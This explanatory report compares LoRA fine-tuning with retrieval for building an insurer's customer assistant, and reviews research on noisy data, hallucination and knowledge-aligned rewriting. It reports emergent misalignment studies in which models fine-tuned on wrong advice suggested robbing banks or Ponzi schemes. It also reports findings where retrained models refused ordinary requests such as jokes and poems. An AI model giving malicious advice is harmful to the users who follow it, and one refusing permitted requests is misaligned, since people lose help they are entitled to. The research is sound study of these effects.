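The correction that LoRA adds to each frozen weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank *r* is the width of the thin matrices, and *α* scales the correction. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, *B* and *A* together have 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 weights, or 3.1 percent as many. O'Neill and colleagues trained 3.07 percent of Qwen3-8B's parameters at that rank.

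This was enough to obtain a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss. Full fine-tuning was at least as good in all 72 matched comparisons, but the margins were tiny. Ranks of 8 and 16 did slightly worse, and going from 64 to 128 doubled the adapter's size for practically no gain. The model's general instruction-following deteriorated about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

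The 98 percent figure is an average over all answer tokens, most of which are wording. The gap could be larger on the few tokens that express numbers and conditions.

### What wrong sample answers do

Researchers study errors in training data by adding them on purpose. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used a set of questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. In one series of runs, the researchers replaced some sample answers with answers to other questions. In another, they kept the answers and added typing errors to about a tenth of the words in the affected inputs. The scores below are F1, which measures how well the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer.

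| Share of examples corrupted | None | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, wrong answers | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, wrong answers | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, typing errors | 85.7 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 83.7 |

Wrong answers did far more damage than typing errors, so the insurer can leave its customers' spelling as it is. The exact sizes of these effects are less reliable, because Llama-2 did much worse with 30 percent wrong answers than with 40, which suggests that a single run can be off by a lot. The models were also old and small, and they could read the right answer in the passage.

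Consistent labeling errors lower accuracy more than random ones. Khan and Misri trained Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that chooses among named options and writes no text. Changing 20 percent of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while changing the same share to the option the model most easily confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Changing 10 percent at random had no detectable effect. Each figure comes from one run on synthetic data, and Khan and Misri note that they used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap.

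The insurer's errors will mostly be consistent, because everyone who works from the old terms writes 30. The overall error rate is then of little use. If 20 of 1,000 pairs concern the cancellation period and all 20 are wrong, the set is 98 percent correct, but it teaches the wrong period with no counterexamples. *DATE-LM* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of true and deliberately falsified facts. The model repeated the false ones far more often than before and got no better at the true ones, many of which it had probably learned in pretraining.

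### Bad advice that spreads beyond its topic

In 2025, researchers found that wrong sample answers can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. They call this emergent misalignment, and it first appeared in models trained to write insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding to ordinary advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and then write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each query. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts, using a grader that counted only malicious, illegal or unethical replies.

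Copies trained on wrong advice showed this misalignment in every field, while copies trained on correct advice showed none. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this to a pattern of internal activity that also appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the retrained copies made them less misaligned. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that becoming more like a malicious one is an easy way to make bad advice more probable.

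When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in the training data, mild misalignment appeared with 25 percent subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75 percent with insecure code. The internal pattern had already strengthened at 5 percent, before any misalignment showed up in responses to the test prompts. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misalignment that 6,000 insecure examples had caused.

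Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, reproduced the effect in three families of open models. Olmo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time after training on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. Training on a random 5 percent of those examples, about 300, produced a similar rate. All 300 were wrong, so this doesn't mean that an otherwise correct set with 5 percent errors would do the same. Removing the 20 percent of examples that the researchers estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent.

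In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data with lower error rates. Their abstract reports that 10 to 25 percent incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the subject, but their tables don't support this. In the coding tests, 4 percent of the untuned model's answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 3 percent after training on 10 percent wrong data and 5 percent after training on 25 percent wrong data. On finance questions, the share of answers rated excellent fell from 89 percent to 16 percent with 10 percent obviously wrong data. But Ouyang and colleagues never trained a copy on entirely correct data, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the fall, for instance because the sample answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own.

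An insurer whose sample answers include a few percent of honest mistakes is in a different situation from these experiments, which used deliberately wrong answers written by one model. Human-written data had a different effect in tests by Wang and colleagues. Even harmless human text made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 training steps, for reasons they did not establish. The 30-day answer is still more likely to harm the insurer's customers. But running a few prompts unrelated to insurance after each round of training takes little effort, and it would reveal a problem that a test about insurance could miss.

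### How many examples, and which ones

OpenAI advises rethinking the task or the prompt if the first 50 examples have no effect, before adding more. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands of examples, but says 100 good ones are better than 1,000 poor ones. Neither company publishes measurements with this advice.

In controlled studies, accuracy and similar measures improve early and then level off, at a point that depends on the task. *SFT-TA* (2025) trained models to find themes in texts, and most of the improvement came within about 300 examples. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a quarter of the training data was enough to give Qwen3-8B most of its improvement on an information extraction task. In the study by Khan and Misri, Laya's accuracy rose from 69.4 percent before training to 74.3 with 143 examples, 84.8 with 1,413 and 86.9 with 2,818. On the Baseten customers' data,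 going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples still lowered the validation loss by about 20 percent for one customer and 8 percent for another.

In all these tasks, the model's input contains the material it needs, and each example demonstrates the same skill again. More examples can lower accuracy when the model has to recall facts instead. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested Llama models on questions they had to answer from their weights alone. Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples and was close to its lowest with the full training sets. An insurer that adds pairs to give its assistant more knowledge could therefore make it worse.

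Microsoft suggests finding out cheaply by training on parts of the set first and seeing how the results change. The insurer could train on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs, and plot the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each size.

If fewer examples are enough, the insurer has to decide which to keep. Many selection methods favor examples that are difficult for the model, on the theory that it learns most from them. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five such methods on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B with three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection often did as well or better, and training on half the data gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of it.

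To find out why, Pandia and colleagues grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how much each selected subset's distribution over the clusters differed from the full set's. Subsets that differed more had lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Difficult examples tend to resemble one another, so choosing them leaves parts of the task uncovered. They then took one example from each cluster. This matched or slightly beat random selection on the multiple-choice sets, and with small subsets it beat every other method on a large, varied collection of instructions.

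Other researchers have had more success with selection. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a selected 10 percent of the data beat training on the full set in nearly every evaluation. Some of those evaluations were pairwise comparisons, including a later version of AlpacaEval, so part of the gain may come from style. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many methods got weaker as the amount of data grew, though one beat random selection by about two points with the same amount of compute. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) also improved on random selection, but only slightly when the pool and the target questions came from the same source.

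That last case applies to the insurer, whose pool consists of its own customers' questions. Elaborate selection adds little to sampling by topic there. The staff time would be better spent checking the 20 answers about cancellation.

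## Whether sample answers teach facts or only manner

Suppose the insurer's staff have checked all 20 answers about cancellation, and every one gives 21 days. Training on them will make the assistant sound more like the staff, but it may not get the assistant to answer 21 days when a customer words the question differently. Many researchers think sample answers are a poor way to teach a model new facts, and some argue that trying to do so also makes the model less accurate about other things.

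### The case that fine-tuning mostly changes manner

The milder view, that sample answers change how a model answers much more than what it knows, rests on two premises. The first is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining. The amounts of text make this plausible. A set of 1,000 sample answers of 100 tokens each contains 100,000 tokens, while the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining used about 5.9 trillion. The second premise is that a small set of answers can turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. A set that small can't contain much information about the world, so it must mainly select a format, such as answering the question and then stopping.

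In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested the second premise. They fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 query-answer pairs. Three quarters of the pairs came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the tuned model, LIMA, with commercial models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 65 percent of the time against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 percent. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* goes further and suggests that a base model can perform strongly with examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

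This is good evidence for the second premise if a good assistant means one that people like. But Zhou and colleagues measured preference and helpfulness, not factual accuracy. In one conversation they print, LIMA's answer wrongly has Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the LIMA results include no benchmark tests. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 longest answers in standard datasets, and GPT-4 and PaLM 2 consistently judged their answers better than those of models trained on LIMA's carefully selected examples. Model judges of that period tended to favor long answers, so it is hard to know how much better the answers really were.

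The hypothesis is also too vague to settle the insurer's question. Even if almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the insurer might still be able to teach it the 200 facts customers ask about.

### What imitation training copied

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured manner and knowledge separately. At the time, many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models nearly matched it. The researchers trained LLaMA on a large mix of ChatGPT conversations and answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitation model also used one 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent.

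Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions with short answers, went the other way. ChatGPT itself scored 31 percent.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

People usually cite this paper for the second row, but in the third row the sample answers did raise accuracy. ChatGPT generated those 6,000 pairs from a handful of examples, so they probably contained few of the test answers. More likely, they taught the model to produce facts it already had, in the form the test required. The test marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the reference, which suits a model trained to reply in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues attribute drops like those in the second row to a mismatch between conversational training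 data and the tests. Both the gains and the drops therefore partly reflect the manner of the answers.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others warned that training may teach a model to guess if the sample answers contain facts that the model lacks. In 2023 this was still a conjecture.

### Training on facts the model did not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question in ten prompts, each with different example questions, and collected 17 answers per prompt. One was the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and the other 16 involved some randomness. They then sorted the questions into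 four groups by the results and trained a separate copy of the model on 6,142 examples from each group.

| The model's answers to the training questions, before training | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 epochs | After 50 epochs, on facts it always got right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Greedy answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
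| Only some random answers right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| No answer right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The test questions covered facts outside the training set, so the table shows how training affected knowledge the model already had. After fifty epochs of training on facts it did not know, the model correctly answered only 56 percent of the questions it had always got right before.

The harm came late. When Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown facts, accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Leaving the unknown examples out made almost no difference up to that point. Accuracy then fell as the model learned them, and a regression over all the mixed training sets gives the size of the effect:

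$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. For such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the best stopping point to 38.8 percent at 50 epochs. A weaker version of the pattern appeared on types of question not included in training. For instance, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model somewhat worse at naming the founders of organizations.

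If the insurer keeps the training run short enough to do no harm, it will probably be too short to teach the new facts.

The second row of the table is evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis. The best training examples were facts that the model got right only some of the time. Training on them gave 69.9 percent accuracy on other facts of that kind, compared with 60.1 percent after training on facts the model always got right. The format was the same in both cases, so the choice of examples affected how much of its knowledge the model could use.

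Fine-tuning can also add facts, at least in a narrow sense. After 50 epochs, the model answered every training question correctly, including those it had never got right before. But each fact appeared in only one question, with one wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could use the fact elsewhere, or whether it would have learned the fact sooner from varied wordings. In *DATE-LM*, a model repeated falsified facts far more often after training, which is further evidence that fine-tuning can add a claim.

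Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, argue that models need extensive evidence to learn a new fact reliably and that fine-tuning sets are usually too small to provide it. An insurer that wants to teach the 21-day rule by fine-tuning should therefore state it in many phrasings and test the model on phrasings kept out of training. It should also check the model's answers on other topics, because *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. An assistant trained on 21 days for cancellation might also start promising refunds within 21 days.

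### How a model learns to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model knows nothing that would help it tell unfamiliar queries apart, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples. In that case, as in pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in those examples.

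Suppose the insurer's set has 100 queries about deadlines the model hasn't learned. Sixty of the sample answers give 14 days, 30 give 30 days, and 10 ask the customer to call. Without the actual deadlines, the model predicts these answers best by matching their proportions. When a customer asks about a deadline outside the set, the model will tend to answer 14 days about 60 percent of the time, in the same firm tone as the sample answers.

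Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct option was always B or C for training questions unfamiliar to the model, while the familiar ones used all four letters equally. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C. A second copy, trained with all four letters equally common in both groups of questions, moved toward an even split among all four.

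Their experiment with trivia questions is more useful to a company. One copy of the model trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For a second copy, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it declined more often as the questions became less familiar. A third copy trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were attached to questions at random, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. So to teach its assistant caution, the insurer has to attach refusals to questions the model can't answer, rather than to random ones.

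Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy on a training set of which half was unknown facts. They report accuracy over attempted questions and the share attempted, which gives these results per 100 questions:

| Sample answers to unknown questions | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Best | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
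| The correct answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, the assistant would give about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones, which is well worth it for insurance deadlines.

Kang and colleagues also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining also lost 3 points, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, since a guess could not score lower. When declining scored zero, it learned to decline them. A guess that is right with probability *p* earns 5*p* − 3 points on average, so guessing then scores better than declining only if *p* is above 60 percent.

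For longer texts, the researchers used a reward model to score the claims, and found that its scores could also be blind guesses. A reward model trained on another model's text scored unfamiliar claims too high. The researchers then trained a second one on samples from Llama 2, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give such claims low scores. The share of true facts in biographies was 47 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 53 percent with the first reward model and 64 percent with the second.

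Forgetting may also explain some of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues counted any known fact that the model could no longer produce as a hallucination, whether the model had learned to guess or had lost the fact. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaplan and colleagues that says models forget existing facts because new ones interfere with them. The "I don't know" results fit both accounts, since replacing the unknown answers also removes the new facts that would interfere. Kang's third copy is harder to explain by forgetting alone. Under either account, repeatedly training a model on facts it lacks is a bad idea unless the company needs those facts badly enough to accept damage elsewhere.

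### Removing what the model cannot recall

If unknown facts in the sample answers cause guessing, taking them out should reduce it. Becker and colleagues, at the speech and language company AppTek and RWTH Aachen University, tested this in August 2026 with current models and ordinary long answers. They call the approach knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. In their own version, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini does all the work except answering the questions in the third step:

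1. It splits each sample answer into claims and sets aside those that require no knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model that is about to be trained answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions got an answer that implies it, and no more than two got one that contradicts it.
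6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the sample answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

The researchers applied this to 3,467 English query-answer pairs from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers. For the base model Qwen 3 4B, 79 percent of the claims that required knowledge counted as known. The rewriting turned 302 answers into refusals, and the whole procedure cost $44.

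The probing removes true claims as well as false ones. One sample answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe, but the base model gave 27 percent all ten times, so the rewritten answer leaves the figure out. The rewriting also introduces some plain errors. One user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten pizza. GPT-5 mini replaced the correct answer with a refusal for lack of information, although no claim had failed the test.

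Becker and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen 3 4B on different versions of the answers. They tested the trained models on 500 WildHalu prompts about a wide range of people, products and places, and on requests for biographies of 500 people. A program split the models' answers into claims and checked them against web pages or Wikipedia. UNIT-cut, in the second row, is an older method that deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.

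| Sample answers | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

With Recall Rewrite, the model refused half the biographies and produced half as many supported claims. Unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. FActScore, another common score, rose from 34 to 76 percent on the biographies, but it counts every refusal as a perfect answer.

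The refusals were mostly justified. The copy trained on the original answers attempted 248 of the 252 biographies that the Recall Rewrite copy refused, and in 224 of them, fewer than 40 percent of its claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Only one of these attempts, the biography of the Brazilian president Lula, was mostly right. The refusals were less accurate on WildHalu, where 8 of the 55 concerned subjects that the copy trained on the original answers described mostly correctly.

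Refusing the hardest subjects raises the percentage of true claims by itself, so this comparison covers only the 248 people whom both copies described. For them, the ordinary copy averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and the Recall Rewrite copy averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, which raised the true share from 49 to 56 percent. Of the 20-point improvement on biographies, about 12 points came from no longer writing about the people the model knew least, and about 8 came from better answers about everyone else. On WildHalu, better answers account for most of the gain.

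UNIT-cut deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It removed nearly a third of the false claims in the biographies while keeping almost all the true ones, and it did not increase refusals. A company that can't have its assistant decline half of its customers' questions may well prefer that result.

These comparisons change several things about the sample answers at once. But Becker and colleagues built three training sets that varied only the share of known claims among those that required knowledge. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

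| Known claims in the sample answers | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three copies trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers contained no unknown claims learned to refuse biographies. This fits Kang's trivia experiment. If a model is trained to answer some unfamiliar questions confidently and to refuse others, unfamiliarity is no longer a reliable cue for refusing.

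Gekhman's regression would predict a steady decline, but in the rest of the table the sets with 50 and 0 percent known claims gave almost the same results. The copy trained on no known claims did slightly better than the one trained on the original answers, where 79 percent were known. Its sample answers averaged 12.6 claims, compared with 18.5 in the originals, and included refusals. Shorter sample answers may therefore reduce errors on their own, by teaching the model to say less. Becker and colleagues did not hold the number of claims constant, and they ran this test on only one model.

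Recall Rewrite also raised the share of supported claims in OLMo 3 7B's biographies from 37 to 47 percent. With Recall Rewrite, Qwen refused 66 percent of the unanswerable questions on a test about invented concepts, up from 44 percent, but it also refused more questions that it should have answered. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for things like jokes and poems.

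These results may not apply to a company's own project, because Becker and colleagues trained base models, while most companies start with a model that already follows instructions. Alibaba's instruction-following version of Qwen 3 4B scored higher than any of the retrained copies, with 60.5 percent of its biography claims supported and more than twice as many supported claims as Recall Rewrite. Nobody has shown that rewriting the sample answers would improve such a model further. Amatya and colleagues started with an instruction-following Llama and found no significant overall gain from any of the five factuality methods they tested, which did not include Recall Rewrite.

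A company's own facts are a bigger problem. The insurer's starting model would almost certainly not recall the 21-day period, so the rewriting would remove that period from all 20 sample answers. The resulting assistant would be less likely to invent a deadline, but it would not have learned the correct one.

### Where sample answers make an assistant more accurate

Sample answers can help with facts that the model has but doesn't produce reliably. An insurance assistant needs many such facts, such as what an excess is or how a no-claims discount works. The insurer can find them by asking its starting model each question several times in different wordings. Gekhman's results suggest favoring the questions that the model gets right only sometimes, though that finding comes from one older model and very short answers.

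Sample answers can also teach a procedure. *Beyond QA Pairs* (Ratnakar, Talasila and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples of product recommendations. Each prompt listed the products and described what a customer needed, and the model had to pick the best match. It chose correctly in 70 of 100 test cases, up from 30 before fine-tuning. The prompt supplied the product facts, so the model only had to learn how to choose.

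Ratnakar and colleagues compared this with answering questions from memory, but their evidence there is weaker. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 5,000 factual pairs, such as how many data centers a company has in California, and another on 5,000 conceptual pairs, such as what a patch panel is. Three model judges gave the conceptual copy higher average scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave it 4.02 and the factual copy 3.62. The researchers conclude that LoRA is probably not the best way to embed facts. But each copy seems to have been tested on its own kind of question, and the paper gives no scores on either kind for a model without fine-tuning. Llama 2 very likely knew what a patch panel was before fine-tuning, so the conceptual test may have been easier.

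Sample answers can teach an assistant to admit that it doesn't know, provided the insurer uses its "please call us" answers for questions that the starting model gets wrong and that the model's input doesn't answer.

The 20 cancellation answers fit one of these cases only if the insurer puts the relevant terms in the input, because the model then has to find the right clause and apply it rather than answer from memory. The insurer should vary the terms between examples, with 21 days in some and 14 or 30 in others, and change the sample answers to match. If the period is always 21 days, the model can lower its loss by memorizing the number without using the clause.

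## Storing company facts in the model or retrieving them from documents

The insurer can't paste its whole document collection into every query, so a retrieval system has to find the right clause and add it to the model's input. This is commonly called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. With RAG, the 21-day period stays in a document, and the model only has to read it.

### From document to answer

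The settings below come from *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026), which used a fairly typical setup. The insurer completes the first two steps in advance, and the others run for every question.

1. **Splitting.** The software cuts each document into passages of 512 tokens, with 50 tokens shared between neighbors. Insurance terms of 20,000 tokens would make 44 passages.
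2. **Indexing.** An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Search.** The same model turns the customer's question into a vector. The software finds the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction and drops any with a cosine similarity below 0.7.
4. **Ranking.** The software sorts the remaining passages by a mixture of vector similarity and shared words.
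5. **Input.** The top three passages go into the prompt with the question. To allow citations, the software labels each passage with its document and clause.
6. **Answer.** The model writes its answer and puts the matching label after each claim.

For a question with vector **q** and a passage with vector **d**, the ranking score is:

$$\text{score} = 0.6\,\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert} + 0.4\times\text{word overlap}$$

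A customer's question, "Can I back out of this?", shares hardly any words with a clause headed "Cancellation", so finding that clause depends on the first term. The second term helps with product codes and clause numbers, where the exact characters matter.

Any of these steps can lose the answer. If one passage gives the 21 days and the next gives the exception for short travel policies, but the search returns only the first, the assistant will tell everyone 21 days. Splitting at clause boundaries makes this less likely. Citations can go wrong too. In a month-long company pilot described in *EvidenT* (2026), some claims didn't match the cited source well, and some citations were difficult to verify. A program can check that clause 7.1 exists, but a person still has to check that it supports the answer.

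### Changing the cancellation period

Suppose the insurer cuts the period from 21 days to 14 for policies sold from 1 April 2027. With retrieval, staff add the new terms and index them, which costs almost nothing. Indexing all 2,168 sections of BMW's car manuals would cost about 2 cents at the price given in the company's study, *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026).

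If the period is stored in the model's weights, staff have to correct the sample answers, retrain the model and repeat the tests when it changes. Even then, the model may still give the old number. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) used LoRA to replace facts in Qwen 3 4B, then asked about them in new wordings. The model still gave the outdated answer 9.8 percent of the time on one benchmark and 6.8 percent on another. After a series of updates, the rate was 17 percent for Qwen 3 4B and 11 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Pretraining leaves similar conflicts between old and new facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases where a model gave an outdated fact although it also had the newer one. Adding a date to the prompt made the model give the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of these cases.

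Retrieval can also restrict access to facts, because the search can exclude documents that the person asking has no right to see before the model receives anything. Weights have no such filter, so if the insurer trains its public assistant on internal limits for settling claims, a customer may be able to extract those limits. Retrieval also leaves a record of which passages the assistant received, which staff can check when a customer complains about a wrong deadline. If the answer came from the weights, staff can't confidently trace it to a particular training example.

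### Comparisons of the two

The best-known comparison is *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). On four-option questions about events too recent for its training data, Mistral 7B got 48.1 percent right unaided, 50.4 percent after fine-tuning on texts about the events, and 87.5 percent with retrieval alone. Training on several paraphrases of each text helped, but accuracy remained far below that with retrieval. The fine-tuning used plain text, not query-answer pairs. *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer, Benara and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study of farming questions, used pairs and got better results from fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 points and retrieval added another 5.

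*Six Failed Runs*, from the University of Toronto, describes a dentistry assistant whose sixth training attempt used 2,198 pairs and scored 10 out of 10 on practice tests. Real users then got vague answers, citations of documents that don't exist, and refusals to answer questions the training had covered. The 50.4 percent score in the 2023 study was about twice the 25 percent expected by chance on four options, not barely better than a coin flip, as *Six Failed Runs* describes it. The more damning result is that training raised the score by only 2.3 points.

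Sturm and colleagues ran the most complete company comparison. They tested four models, each unaltered, fine-tuned, with retrieval, and with both fine-tuning and retrieval. GPT-4o wrote the questions from BMW's car manuals and vehicle-quality tickets, and also judged the answers. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. On the manuals, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 13,936 training pairs did not detectably change its accuracy (*p* = 0.60), though it shortened the average answer from 166 tokens to 26. Fine-tuning also did not detectably improve Llama 3.3 70B when it already had retrieval.

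They also estimated what a correct answer costs when a person checks every answer and sometimes has to do the work:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{G + V + H(1-R)(1-S)}{1-R(1-S)}$$

The full cost of answering a question includes generating an answer, checking it (10 cents), and, if it is wrong, either retrying or having a person answer instead ($1). Based on price formulas, a GPT-4o answer about the manuals costs roughly 0.3 cents to generate without retrieval and 0.5 cents with it. If retrieval raised accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, and users retried after half of the wrong answers, the full cost would fall from 38 cents to 16, so retrieval would save far more in labor than it adds in computing. On the difficult quality tickets, one unaltered model cost $1.43 per correct answer, more than having a person answer.

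The strongest evidence for storing facts in the weights comes from a Beijing heating company. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (*Wnuan*, 2026) turned the company's internal documents into about 221,000 query-answer pairs, roughly six per passage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these pairs, mixed with general examples, and then used reinforcement learning on the questions the model still got wrong. The table gives the share of 707 test questions with a correct or partly correct answer. The last two columns show how adding retrieval changed that share, split by whether the search found any passage from the right area of the business.

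| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval | Change, right area found (433 questions) | Change, not found (274) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 52.8% | 73.0% | +35.8 | −4.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 80.1% | 76.2% | +6.5 | −20.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 81.8% | −2.5 | −21.2 |

So a company can teach a model its facts if it trains on enough wordings of each. But the 91.5 percent score overstates the model's accuracy because it includes partly correct answers. Shi and colleagues also report a score that gives those answers half credit, and together the two scores imply that 65 percent of the answers were fully correct and 26 percent partly correct. About 16 percent contained unsupported facts, and the remaining errors often involved exact numbers, dates and omitted conditions, which are what an insurer most needs to get right. The test questions were also close to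 the training data. Even after the researchers removed exact duplicates, 458 of the 707 questions had a very similar training question. The retrieval method was tested with a poor search, which found nothing from the right area for 39 percent of the questions.

Buskila's experiment also favored training over retrieval, but it used a different kind of question. The general model Gemma 3 4B got 46.4 percent of 1,273 medical exam questions right, and MedGemma 4B, which Google had adapted to medicine, got 53.3 percent. Retrieval changed neither score significantly. These questions mostly require a diagnosis or a next step, so no single passage supplies the answer, and the searchable texts were explanations from another exam rather than authoritative sources. By contrast, a single clause written by the insurer answers a question like "How many days do I have to cancel?"

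### Training a model to use the documents

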